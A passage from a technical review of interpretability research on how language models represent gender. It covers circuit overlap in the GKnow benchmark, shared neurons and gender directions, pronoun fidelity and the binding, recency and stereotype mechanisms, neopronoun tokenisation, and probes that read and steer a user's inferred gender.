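The double move closed 98% of the gap between men's and women's names in both rows, even though the vector came from the occupation task. This is the best evidence that the two predictions depend on the same thing in this model. However, an activation moved twice as far may be unlike that of any real name. At normal strength, the swap closed only 30% of the occupation gap. Doubling the move more than tripled its effect, so a nonlinear response in the later layers explains at least part of this shortfall. The names may also differ in other ways that matter.

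The experiment also uses only one kind of cue, a name, and shows that it leads to two kinds of prediction. It doesn't test whether "nurse" as a cue has the same effect inside the model as "Mary".

### The GKnow grid

Veloso and Schütze's benchmark, GKnow, uses the same five kinds of word as cues and as predictions. Pairing each kind of cue with the four other kinds of prediction makes a grid of 20 tasks, with a row for each kind of prediction and a column for each kind of cue. The table gives one example from each row.

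| Predicted word | Cue in the example | Example prompt | Expected word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | Stereotype | "The nurse cried because" | she |
| Explicit indicator | Name | "Lisa's gender is? Answer:" | female |
| Name | Gendered noun | "The aunt is called" | Susan |
| Gendered noun | Name | "Karen wants to be a" | waitress |
| Stereotyped word | Gendered noun | "The duchess is very" | polite |

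Veloso and Schütze used 6,992 of the full benchmark's 91,490 prompts. They count a task as stereotypical if either the cue or the predicted word is a stereotype, and as factual otherwise.

They looked for circuits in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B, using EAP-IG. Their main analysis covers only the top two rows of the grid, the pronoun tasks and the indicator tasks, because the models give the other expected words very little probability. In the indicator tasks, the model has to produce "female", "male", "woman" or "man" after questions such as "The gender of the nurse is? Answer:". The analysis leaves out predicting an occupation from a name, so the only task it shares with Dunefsky and Cohan's experiment is predicting a pronoun from a name.

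### Overlap between the circuits

For each of the eight tasks, Veloso and Schütze added edges in steps of 10,000 and kept the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's behaviour. They compared circuits by edge overlap, node overlap and cross-task faithfulness, which is how much of one task's behaviour another task's circuit recovers. The table averages their published figures over pairs of different tasks.

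| Circuits compared | Llama: edge overlap | Llama: node overlap | Llama: faithfulness | OLMo: edge overlap | OLMo: node overlap | OLMo: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun circuit on another pronoun task | 0.52 | 0.66 | 82% | 0.40 | 0.72 | 94% |
| Indicator circuit on another indicator task | 0.23 | 0.59 | 75% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 85% |
| Indicator circuit on a pronoun task | 0.21 | 0.52 | 71% | 0.26 | 0.64 | 95% |
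| Pronoun circuit on an indicator task | 0.21 | 0.52 | 46% | 0.26 | 0.64 | 73% |

The node overlaps are weak evidence of a shared gender mechanism, even though they look high. Li and Subramani found an overlap of 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks unrelated to gender. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade text, also found that nodes overlapped much more than edges, because different tasks use the same components but connect them differently.

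Edge overlap is more specific, but it depends on circuit size. If a circuit of 10,000 edges lies entirely inside one of 100,000, the overlap is only 0.1. In Llama, the circuit for guessing an indicator from a stereotype has an edge overlap of only 0.07 with the circuit for predicting a pronoun after "the woman", yet it recovers 77% of the behaviour on that pronoun task. The overlap is probably low because the stereotype circuit is much larger.

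### Running one circuit on another task

Veloso and Schütze conclude that circuits transfer better within one type of prediction than across types. For example, they report that Llama's indicator circuits have an average faithfulness of 77.2% on indicator tasks and 72.9% on pronoun tasks, although the individual pronoun-task scores in their grid average 71.4%. The gap is small, and the 77.2% includes each circuit's score on its own task. Without those scores, the average falls to 74.6%.

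Transfer in the opposite direction supports the paper's conclusion much better. Llama's pronoun circuits recover 82% of the behaviour on other pronoun tasks but only 46% on indicator tasks. Perhaps answering a question about someone's gender requires everything that choosing a pronoun does, plus extra components for handling the question. Indicator circuits would then contain most of what pronoun tasks need, but pronoun circuits would lack these extra components. OLMo shows the same asymmetry with higher percentages, and its indicator circuits do better on pronoun tasks than on other indicator tasks.

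A large circuit might also recover much of the behaviour on any task. Hanna and colleagues found near-zero transfer between most unrelated tasks in GPT-2 small, which suggests that figures of 70% or more do reflect something shared, although one of the exceptions to their finding was a large circuit. Running the GKnow circuits on a task without gender, such as choosing between "is" and "are", would show how much of the transfer comes from size.

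The next table shows the results by cue. Each figure is the average faithfulness of one circuit on the seven tasks it wasn't built for.

| Cue used to find the circuit | Llama, pronoun circuit | Llama, indicator circuit | OLMo, pronoun circuit | OLMo, indicator circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicator | 54% | – | 83% | – |
| Pronoun | – | 62% | – | 85% |
| Name | 60% | 59% | 79% | 92% |
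| Gendered noun | 60% | 87% | 83% | 94% |
| Stereotype | 71% | 83% | 83% | 93% |

Veloso and Schütze report that circuits found with names transfer worst and circuits found with gendered nouns transfer best. They suggest this is because the nouns are more varied, since the list includes relatives, jobs and titles, whereas there are only 20 names. The best single circuit in both models is a noun circuit. But Llama's noun circuit for pronouns does no better than its name circuit, and stereotype circuits transfer about as well as noun circuits overall. In OLMo, the name circuit for indicators is nearly as good as any other.

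Llama's name circuits transfer poorly, which matters because much of the research on pronouns uses names. A circuit found with "Mary" and "John" recovers 83% of Llama's pronoun behaviour for nouns such as "sister" and 71% for stereotypes such as "nurse", but only about 30% of its behaviour when it has to state the gender of either kind of word.

### Stereotypes and facts in the same circuits

Veloso and Schütze describe severe entanglement between factual and stereotypical predictions, meaning that both rely on the same parts of the model. In their most striking example, Llama's circuit for guessing an indicator from a stereotype recovers 100% of the behaviour on a factual task, where the cue is a pronoun. However, their published proportions imply that this factual task has only about 16 prompts. The task is also easy to transfer to, since the noun circuit recovers 98% of the behaviour and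 the name circuit 82%.

Llama's circuit for stereotypes recovers 87–97% of the behaviour on the three factual pronoun tasks, but the factual circuits recover only 55–75% of the behaviour on stereotypes. Predicting a pronoun for a nurse therefore seems to use most of the factual circuits plus other components, perhaps ones that link the occupation to a gender. The difference is smaller in OLMo, where the stereotype circuit recovers 98–100% on the factual tasks and the factual circuits recover 84–91% on stereotypes.

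Targeting that extra part may not be enough to remove stereotypes while keeping facts. When Veloso and Schütze switched off Llama neurons that only a stereotype task relied on, the predictions hardly changed.

The choice of corrupted prompts may exaggerate the entanglement. For stereotypes, Veloso and Schütze replaced a feminine word such as "nurse" with "male" and a masculine one with "woman". As in the GPT-2 studies, this contrast can let components that respond only to factual gender into the stereotype circuit. The circuit would then work well on factual tasks even if the model handled the two kinds of gender separately. The same contrast could also produce the asymmetry between stereotypes and facts. Repeating the search with "nurse" replaced by "mechanic" would show how much entanglement remains.

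### Shared neurons

The neuron results avoid this problem, because Veloso and Schütze scored each neuron by raising its activation from zero to its normal value, without a second prompt. They did this for all 20 tasks and compared the 100 highest-scoring neurons from each. Two random lists of 100 would usually share no neurons.

| Tasks compared | Shared neurons, Llama | Shared neurons, OLMo |
|---|---|---|
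| Noun to pronoun, stereotype to pronoun | 70 | 84 |
| Name to pronoun, noun to pronoun | 40 | 83 |
| Name to pronoun, stereotype to pronoun | 42 | 76 |
| Noun to indicator, stereotype to indicator | 57 | 76 |
| Name to pronoun, name to indicator | 6 | 28 |
| Name to pronoun, name to stereotyped word | 3 | 30 |

In Llama, the neurons used to predict a pronoun for "sister" overlap more with those used for "nurse" than with those used for "Mary". This supports the view that stereotypes and explicitly gendered nouns are entangled, without relying on the contrast with "male".

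The last row compares nearly the same two tasks as Dunefsky and Cohan, and shows almost no overlap in Llama. This doesn't refute a shared gender direction, because high-scoring neurons are often those that write the answer. A neuron that makes " she" more likely need not make "nurse" more likely, even if the same earlier signal activates the neurons for both words. Veloso and Schütze also point out that the lists for predicting occupations are less reliable, because the models give the expected words so little probability.

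Shared neurons may also have nothing to do with gender. With a baseline of zero, a neuron that makes every pronoun more likely gets a high score on every pronoun task. Veloso and Schütze call a neuron interpretable if a gendered word is among the ten tokens it raises or lowers most, so such neurons count as interpretable. One of their OLMo examples raises "they", "he" and "she" together. Their three Llama examples for pronouns raise "him" or "his" and lower "he", so they seem to distinguish grammatical forms of the masculine pronoun.

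Other OLMo examples look like real gender neurons. Neuron 8077 in layer 31 has "she", "her" and "woman" at one end of its list of tokens and "spokesman", "handsome" and "Brothers" at the other. It ranks highly on all four pronoun tasks and on predicting gendered nouns from names. Neuron 6458 in layer 29 separates "her" from "he" and ranks highly on both pronoun and indicator tasks.

OLMo seems to share more neurons between tasks than Llama does, and its circuits seem to transfer better. The models also differ in the edges common to all eight circuits, where Llama's middle layers rely mainly on attention heads, while OLMo's mostly connect one MLP to another. A finding about shared gender components in one model may therefore not hold in another, even one of similar size.

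### The same direction in other models

Identifying circuits and neurons doesn't show which directions the tasks use. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) looked for a gender direction in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. They used the ten word pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues, except "Mary" and "John", and averaged each word's activations over 6,000 Wikipedia sentences. They took the first principal component of the differences between paired words as the gender direction.

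They then tested the direction, which was built from nouns and pronouns, on 470 American first names. In Llama, a classifier given only a name's position along the direction predicted the name's usual gender with 75% accuracy, the same as a classifier given the whole activation. The position-only classifier was more accurate than the other in OLMo (81% against 77%) and Phi (71% against 66%), and less accurate in Mistral (68% against 74%). These accuracies are modest, perhaps partly because the list includes names common to both women and men, but the direction still generalises to names in all four models.

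Stereotypes move names along the same gender direction. An and colleagues used prompts that repeat the name, such as "Robin is a nurse. Is Robin male or female? Answer: Robin is", and compared the name's position along the direction before and after the occupation was mentioned. Occupations with more women moved the name towards the feminine end, and those with more men moved it towards the masculine end. The effect was larger for ambiguous names than for strongly gendered ones. This connects stereotyped occupations such as "nurse" to gendered names such as "Mary", but the evidence comes from decoding, and An and colleagues did not change the activations to test whether the model's answer depends on them.

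The direction was a less reliable guide to occupational bias. An and colleagues put all 470 names into biographies from 28 occupations and asked each model for the person's occupation, using about 3.5 million prompts per model. For each occupation, they measured how strongly accuracy depended on the name's usual gender, and how strongly the predicted probability depended on the name's position along the direction. Across occupations, the two measures correlated at 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral. Predictions based on the direction missed some real biases, including the one for "nurse", and included biases for "physician" and "accountant" that didn't appear in the models' answers. Names may therefore influence occupation predictions through more than one direction, or the models may use a somewhat different direction from the one derived from word pairs.

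Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, prompted eight chat and instruction models to identify which gender a sentence describes. For each model, they computed a vector from the activations, giving more weight to sentences the model classified more confidently. On new sentences, the position along the vector had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.98 with the model's preference for feminine over masculine words.

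They tested whether the vector carries over to other tasks in Qwen-1.8B, the smallest model. When the model filled a gap with a pronoun, the position of its activations along the vector correlated at 0.82 with its preference for feminine pronouns. Names in questions about people's jobs also fell on the expected sides. Shifting activations along the vector changed the pronoun preferences and narrowed most of the largest gaps between the job titles the model gave to women and men, so the evidence is causal as well as correlational.

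But the vector needed adjusting for the pronoun task, where most prompts were on the feminine side of zero, including many for which the model preferred a masculine pronoun. The shifts worked properly only after Cyberey and colleagues subtracted the task's average activation. The tasks therefore seem to share a direction but not a neutral point, so the same position can go with a feminine preference in one task and a masculine one in another.

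### Connecting shared edges to shared directions

GKnow is compatible with Dunefsky and Cohan's experiment because two tasks can share an edge without sharing a feature. Each edge in Llama carries a vector of 4,096 numbers. Suppose an edge carried only two, with the pronoun depending on the first and the occupation on the second. Both circuits would need that edge, and each would work on the other's task, because keeping an edge keeps both numbers. The two feature vectors would still be at right angles. Tasks can also share a feature but no edges, if two heads read the same direction from "Mary" and send it along separate routes.

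The cosine of 0.966 shows that two predictions use nearly the same direction from a name on one route in GPT-Neo. It is not evidence about other routes, cues or models. GKnow covers more cues and two newer models, but it does not establish what information the shared edges carry.

One experiment could connect the two, by finding a direction for every task in the grid and testing each one on all the others. In Llama or OLMo, a researcher would use DAS or observable propagation to find the direction for task $i$ at the cue word, then swap positions along it in the prompts for task $j$:

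$$T_{ij} = \frac{\text{shift in task } j \text{ along the direction for task } i}{\text{shift in task } j \text{ along its own direction}}$$

If the model has one gender feature, $T_{ij}$ should be close to 1 throughout the grid. If the tasks share components but use different directions, $T_{ij}$ should be low even where the circuits transfer well. Limiting the swaps to edges shared by two circuits would test what information those edges carry.

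The swaps should be at normal strength, the stereotype prompts should contrast two occupations, and directions from unrelated tasks should have little effect. None of this needs new methods, and *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* already checks its circuits with both steering and DAS. Two studies give rough answers for a few cells of the grid. Dunefsky and Cohan shifted pronoun predictions with an occupation direction, though only at double strength, and Cyberey and colleagues shifted predictions of pronouns and job titles with a direction from indicator prompts. Both studies used small models, and neither used a direction learned from "nurse" to change what a model predicts for "Mary".

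## Pronoun choice when the text mentions several people

Most of the prompts in the previous sections mention one person, so every gender cue is about that person. A text about two people is harder. For example, a story might begin "The technician thought that they had been having a bad day" and then describe an energetic customer, adding that "she had slept deeply". The model then has to supply the pronoun after "The technician said that". The right answer is " they", since the story has already used that pronoun for the technician. But the model could instead choose " she", the most recent pronoun, or " he", which many models associate with technicians.

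A gender direction alone isn't enough to choose the right pronoun when a text mentions several people. Suppose the technician in a story is "he" and the customer is "she", and a second version swaps the pronouns. Both versions contain one masculine and one feminine cue, so a model that only added up the cues would choose the same pronoun for the technician in both. The model may still use a gender direction to turn a cue into a pronoun, but first it has to select the right cue. Attention heads make that selection with their QK parts, which Dunefsky and Cohan's observable propagation leaves out.

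### Linking facts about the same person

Researchers call this kind of linking binding. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied it in nine models, using texts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" followed by a question about who loves pie. They patched the last token's vector between texts that arrange the names and foods differently, and separated three mechanisms:

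- The positional mechanism works out that "pie" is in the second pair and retrieves the name from the second pair.
- The lexical mechanism finds the pair that contains the word in the question and retrieves the other member.
- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the answer itself, which works only if that word is in the text.

To check that the pointer wasn't simply the answer, the researchers patched in a pointer to a word missing from the text. The model didn't produce that word, but it did when they patched one layer later, after the model had followed the pointer.

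The positional mechanism works well for the first and last pairs in a list, but it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle of a list of 20. A story about a technician and a customer has only two people, so position might be enough, though a lexical match could also work. The pronoun comes after the noun, so attention can copy information about the technician to the position of "they", and the model can retrieve it from there when the technician is mentioned again.

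### Pronoun fidelity and RUFF

Pronoun fidelity means reusing the pronoun that a text has given someone, whatever pronouns it uses for other people. *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) introduced the task with RUFF, a dataset of over five million short stories built from templates. Each story introduces a person by one of 60 occupations and a pronoun, then has up to five distractor sentences about a second person with a different pronoun. The last sentence has a blank for a pronoun that can only refer to the first person. The pronouns are "he", "she", singular "they" and "xe", in three grammatical cases.

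The researchers filled the blank with each of the four pronouns in turn and took the version to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. On a sample of 600 stories, two people each chose the right pronoun 99.8% of the time.

The 37 models tested are now old; the most capable include the Llama 2 family from 2023. All of them beat chance without distractors, but a single distractor sentence lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. With five distractors, Llama-2-70B scored 37%, against 25% for guessing. Autoregressive models got steadily worse with more distractors, mostly because they repeated the distractor's pronoun. Encoder-only models, which read a text in both directions, regained some accuracy with further distractors after the first, and more of their errors matched the pronoun they preferred when given no story.

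The low scores on RUFF are even more striking because a model could get a perfect score without tracking anyone, just by repeating the first pronoun in the story, which is always the right answer. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) found that distractors still caused large drops in German, even though articles and nouns also mark gender, and that most errors again repeated the distractor's pronoun.

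Gautam (2026), in *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, tested six models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the output of its reasoning model R1, mainly solutions to problems in mathematics, code and logic. Across six datasets, including RUFF with no distractors and with one, the fine-tuned models were 31% more accurate in relative terms than the original models. Their accuracy was still only just above chance on the datasets that have a chance level.

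Part of the gain came from better instruction-following, since five of the six original models had no instruction training. The sixth, Llama-3.3-70B, already had it and got worse on RUFF without distractors. Ordinary instruction training also improved the Qwen models' pronoun fidelity more than DeepSeek's training did. These are small or medium-sized models from early 2025, so the results are a poor guide to the newest reasoning models.

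### Binding, recency and stereotype

RUFF shows which mistakes models make, but not what happens inside them. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, turned the possible explanations into three hypotheses about a model's internals:

- Binding: the model retrieves the pronoun that the text has linked to the technician, " they".
- Recency: the model repeats the most recent pronoun, " she".
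- Stereotype: the model uses the pronoun it associates with technicians, " he", and ignores the story.

Ten instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, each chose between "he", "she" and "they". Their accuracy averaged 79% without a distractor and 58% with one.

To measure a model's stereotypes, the researchers gave it the final sentence without the story. "Stereotype" isn't always a good name for the result. OLMo-2-1B preferred "he" for all 60 occupations, including nurse, and OLMo-2-7B preferred "she" for all but five. These two models' results mostly reflect a constant preference for one pronoun rather than an association between gender and occupation.

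### Searching with Boundless DAS

Boundless DAS, the variant of distributed alignment search that also learns how many dimensions to swap, rotates the activation and gives each rotated coordinate $i$ a weight between 0 and 1:

$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - c_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{c_2 - i}{\beta}\right)$$

The new coordinate is $m_i$ times the source prompt's value plus $1 - m_i$ times the base prompt's. The boundaries $c_1$ and $c_2$ are learned, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Training lowers $\beta$ from 50 to 0.1. Suppose the boundaries are at 0 and 10. At first, coordinates 5 and 12 have almost the same weight $m_i$, about 0.27, so gradient descent can move the boundaries gradually. At the end, coordinate 5 has a weight of 1 and coordinate 12 has a weight of 0, so the method swaps coordinate 5 and leaves coordinate 12 unchanged.

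Trinley and colleagues trained such subspaces in six of the ten models. They built three diagnostic datasets of 14,400 prompt pairs each, one meant to isolate each hypothesis. In each dataset, the other two hypotheses predict the same pronoun for the source prompt. The table shows how often swapping a hypothesis's subspace gave the pronoun it predicts on its own dataset. Guessing among three pronouns would be right 33% of the time.

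| Model | Binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 80% | 58% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 79% | 89% | 38% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 75% | 84% | 69% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 76% | 78% | 89% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52% | 70% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 87% | 95% |

Most of these scores are well above chance, so each hypothesis has some causal support in most of the models. But the datasets don't isolate the hypotheses very well. The hypothesis a dataset was built to isolate got the highest score in only 10 of 18 cases. On the binding dataset, for example, Qwen's stereotype subspace scored 100%.

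One possible reason is that the source stories in the paper's examples leave out the customer. The technician's pronoun is then also the most recent one, so binding and recency should predict the same pronoun. For two of the datasets, however, the paper lists a different pronoun for recency, one that doesn't occur in the source story. Unless the full data differ from the examples, these datasets can't cleanly separate binding from recency.

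### Do binding and stereotype share a subspace?

If the three subspaces are distinct, each should work mainly on its own dataset. Trinley and colleagues froze the learned rotations and tested each on all three datasets. The recency rotation did best on the recency dataset in all six models, scoring 68% to 99%, and worst on the stereotype dataset in all six. They conclude that the binding and stereotype subspaces overlap, while the recency subspace is distinct.

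This is plausible because in both binding and stereotyping the model starts from the occupation and retrieves a pronoun for it, using the story for binding and its training for stereotyping. It would also fit Veloso and Schütze's finding that factual and stereotypical gender are entangled.

However, similar scores don't prove that two subspaces are the same. In OLMo-2-7B, the binding and stereotype rotations scored 35% and 34% on the recency dataset, but both scores are about chance, so they show only that neither rotation worked there. In Gemma-2-9B, the binding rotation scored 44% on the stereotype dataset, while the stereotype rotation scored 70%. A more direct test would be to measure the angles between the two subspaces in models where both are in the same layer. The recency rotation also did best on the binding dataset in four of the six models, which is odd if that dataset isolates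 binding.

The paper also cites differences in depth as a first sign that the mechanisms are separate. But its text and tables disagree about some layers, giving both layer 8 and layer 14 for binding in OLMo-2-7B, so the exact depths are not reliable evidence.

### What the 91–99.5% measures

Trinley and colleagues next modelled how the three mechanisms combine. If binding predicts pronoun $g$, recency $r$ and stereotype $s$, their mixture gives pronoun $a$ the logit

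$$w_G\,\mathbf{1}\{a = g\} + w_R[r]\,\mathbf{1}\{a = r\} + w_S[s]\,\mathbf{1}\{a = s\}$$

Each $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weights were fitted to the probabilities that each of the ten models gave the three pronouns after patching. According to the abstract, the combination accounts for 91–99.5% of model behaviour, described in a figure as a share of the model's predictions.

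The score is the Jensen-Shannon similarity between two probability distributions, not a share of predictions. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap at all. Suppose a model gives "he" 45%, "she" 35% and "they" 20%, and the mixture predicts 35%, 45% and 20%. The similarity is 0.99, even though the mixture wrongly makes "she" the most likely pronoun.

Giving each of the three pronouns equal probability already scores fairly high. It always scores at least 0.54, and it scores 0.73 against a model that puts 90% on one pronoun and splits the rest equally. The paper doesn't report this baseline. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, whose approach it follows, report one for their task with 20 options. Equal probabilities scored 0.44 to 0.57 there, and the full mixture scored 0.94 to 0.96, which is a much more convincing gap.

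The table summarises the pronoun mixtures over the ten models.

| Mechanisms in the mixture | Average similarity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.963 | 0.915 | 0.995 |
| Recency and stereotype | 0.961 | 0.915 | 0.994 |
| Binding and stereotype | 0.947 | 0.871 | 0.991 |
| Binding and recency | 0.943 | 0.859 | 0.987 |
| Stereotype only | 0.938 | 0.870 | 0.991 |
| Recency only | 0.937 | 0.856 | 0.985 |
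| Binding only | 0.891 | 0.700 | 0.980 |

Each mechanism does well on its own, and the full mixture beats recency or stereotype alone by only about 0.025 on average. The headline figure is therefore weak evidence that models combine all three.

Trinley and colleagues also conclude that binding contributes little, because removing it hardly changes the score. But their formula makes binding easy to replace. In the technician story, the three mechanisms predict three different pronouns. A weight of 2 on binding and 0 on the others gives "they" a probability of 79%. Without a binding term, weights of −2 on recency and stereotype give exactly the same probabilities. The formula allows negative weights, so a mixture without binding can produce the same result by lowering the probabilities of the other two pronouns. Recency and stereotype also have a separate weight for each pronoun, which lets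 them account for a general preference for, say, "he", while binding has only one weight.

Qwen2.5-72B chose the right pronoun in 82% of stories with a distractor, where repeating the most recent pronoun is always wrong. Yet removing binding lowered its similarity score only from 0.964 to 0.962. The model's accuracy also makes it seem more likely that the score is insensitive to binding than that the model hardly uses binding.

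### Heads that copy words and heads that copy concepts

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attention heads that copy from earlier text. Token-level heads copy individual tokens and are needed for repeating nonsense. Concept-level heads copy whole words as units of meaning and are involved in tasks such as translation. Without the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word.

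Trinley and colleagues expected binding and stereotype to depend on concept-level heads, and recency to depend on token-level heads. They took stories about two people, swapped the order in which the two were introduced, and patched each head's output at the last token from one version into the other. They ranked the heads on 50 stories, then switched off the highest-ranked heads on 50 other stories.

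| Model | Concept-level heads off | Accuracy | Token-level heads off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 100% → 96% | 21 | 48% → 76% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 94% → 16% | 72 | 80% → 44% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 80% → 16% | 41 | 34% → 8% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 98% → 70% | 61 | 68% → 64% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 98% → 86% | 49 | 80% → 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 88% → 30% | 1 | 46% → 90% |

The token-level figures for Llama and OLMo-2-7B may contain misprints, because they don't match the differences that the paper gives alongside them.

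The concept-level results are the strongest evidence in the paper. In three models, switching off 11 to 29 heads removed most of the ability to choose the right pronoun, while switching off the same number of random heads lowered accuracy by at most 7 points. In the two smaller OLMo models, accuracy fell well below chance, which means they systematically chose a wrong pronoun rather than choosing at random.

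The results don't show that binding and stereotype use the same heads, though. In the paper's example, the technician's stated pronoun, "he", is also the stereotyped one, so a head that carried either the binding or the stereotype would rank highly. Stories in which the technician is "she" would distinguish between them.

The token-level results are harder to interpret. The paper describes this route as spread over many heads, which fits the OLMo models, but in Qwen a single head made a difference of 44 points. The paper interprets the improvements in Qwen and Llama as a sign that recency competes with correct retrieval. But in the example for this test, the technician's sentence comes last, so the most recent pronoun is also the correct one, and removing a tendency to repeat it shouldn't help.

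### Singular "they"

Accuracy on "they" varies widely between models, and a high score can be misleading. In stories with one distractor, Llama-3.1-8B was right 97% of the time when the answer was "they", but only 33% when it was "he" and 24% when it was "she". OLMo-2-7B was right 5% of the time for "they", 99% for "he" and 33% for "she". Both patterns look more like a preference for one pronoun than like tracking the people in the story. Qwen2.5-72B was much more balanced, with 84% for "they", 78% for "he" and 85% for "she".

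Singular "they" adds a difficulty because the same word is also a plural. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021) found that classifiers trained on BERT representations were worse at separating singular "they" from plural "they" than at separating "he" from plural "they". *How Conservative are Language Models?* (2022) found that a model was clearly less accurate at working out whom a pronoun referred to when English texts used singular "they".

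### Neopronouns

Neopronouns are newer sets such as xe/xem/xyr and ze/zir/zir. In *MISGENDERED*, Hossain, Dev and Singh (2023) told models which pronouns a person uses and asked them to fill in a missing pronoun. Average accuracy was 34.2% for gender-neutral pronouns such as "they" and 7.7% for neopronouns. In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and found notable improvements for "he", "she" and "they" but inconsistent results for neopronouns. According to *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), most models replaced neopronouns with "he" or "she", and rarer sets such as "thon" and "co" were harder for them than "xe" and "ze".

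However, neopronouns aren't always harder for models than "they". On RUFF without distractors, autoregressive models with at least 6.7 billion parameters did better on "xe" than on "they", and a 13-billion-parameter Llama model got 96% of the "xe" stories right. Perhaps an unusual word is easy to copy when the story contains no one else's pronouns.

Models may have to infer what a neopronoun means, and they can get it wrong. One of the reasoning models that Gautam tested worked out the object form "aer" by analogy with "him" and "them". In another case, a model decided that "co" must refer to a couple, and called the person "he" in its reasoning.

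Part of the difficulty comes from tokenisation. Byte-pair encoding, the usual method, builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging pieces of text that often occur together, so rare words stay split into several tokens. *Tokenization Matters* (Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2023) found that forms of "he" and "she" averaged 1.20 tokens, compared with 1.87 for neopronouns. The tokeniser keeps "him" whole but splits "xem" into "x" and "em", and "xir" into "x" and "ir". These pieces also occur in many unrelated words, so their vectors contain little information about pronouns.

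To test whether the splitting matters, Ovalle and colleagues gave each form of "xe" its own token and fine-tuned Pythia models on biographies, some of which they had rewritten with "xe". The smallest model originally chose the right form of "xe" less than 1% of the time. When a tenth of the data was rewritten, fine-tuning raised this to 14% with the old tokens and 38% with the new ones. Training only the token embeddings, old and new, raised it to 54%. The training texts were the same, so tokenisation makes a difference. But it isn't the whole explanation, because "xe" itself was already a single token and the original models hardly ever chose it.

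Splitting also makes neopronouns harder to study. A researcher can compare the logits of " she" and " he" at one step, but "xem" takes two:

$$P(\text{xem}) = P(\text{x}) \times P(\text{em} \mid \text{x})$$

The first factor also includes the probability of every other word that starts with the token "x". RUFF avoids the problem by comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, but a method that patches one position and reads one logit can't do that. Trinley and colleagues left "xe" out partly for this reason, so their evidence about binding, recency and stereotype covers only "he", "she" and "they".

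## The writer's gender and grammatical gender

The pronouns in the previous sections refer to people mentioned in the text. The writer has a gender too, but English "I" and "you" don't mark it, so a model can answer a question without choosing a word that depends on it. Grammatical gender is even less like the gender marked by "she" and "he", because in French and German it also applies to words for objects such as tables and forks. Researchers have used probes, patching and sparse features to look for both inside language models, but they may not have found the same thing, even where their methods were similar.

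### Reading and changing the user's gender

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict a user's gender from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. Real chats are rarely labelled with the user's gender, so they had language models write 2,400 conversations with a male or female user. They told the models to make the conversations reflect the user's gender, which probably made them more stereotyped than real ones. They dropped a planned non-binary category, partly because the generated data mixed gender identity with sexual orientation.

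The study trained two kinds of probe, which differ only in where they read the activations. A reading probe reads them at the end of a sentence added to the chat, "I think the gender of this user is". A control probe reads them at the end of the user's message, just before the model answers.

To steer the model, they added a multiple of a probe's weight vector to the activations in layers 20 to 29. The model answered 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, once steered towards "female" and once towards "male". GPT-4 then had to match each pair of answers to the two genders, a task where random guessing would be right half the time.

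| Probe | Accuracy at reading gender | Successful steering |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 94% | 80% (24 of 30) |
| Control | 91% | 93% (28 of 30) |

A difference of four questions is small, but the control probes were also worse at reading and better at steering for age, education and socioeconomic status. As with the gender of people in a text, the best direction for reading was not the best one for changing the output. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes steered better because they were trained on the model's activity across many kinds of request. The reading probe may also have partly found a direction for producing the words "male" and "female", since the model is about to write one of them at the end of "I think the gender of this user is".

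GPT-2, which is not a chat model, also seems to infer the gender of a text's author. In a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Inferred Author Gender as a Variable Affecting LLM Behaviour*, Hiebert (2026) found that a simple prompt made GPT-2 estimate the author's gender in some contexts. The estimate depended on stereotypes about both style and subject matter. Interventions with a linear probe suggested that it influences what GPT-2 writes next.

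Stereotypes can even outweigh what users say about themselves. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) used probes and models' answers to study conversations in which users state their identity and then mention stereotyped things. All the models tested sometimes inferred a gender that contradicted the user's statement. This resembles the technician story in the previous section, where a model can follow either the stated pronoun or the stereotype.

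### A name that leaves the answer unchanged

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, compared wording and a name as evidence about a user's gender. They had GPT-4 rewrite each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One style has more hedges, tag questions, expressive adjectives and uses of "we", which earlier studies found more often in women's language. The other is more direct. For example, "Could you possibly help us out by drafting a cover letter" becomes "Write a cover letter".

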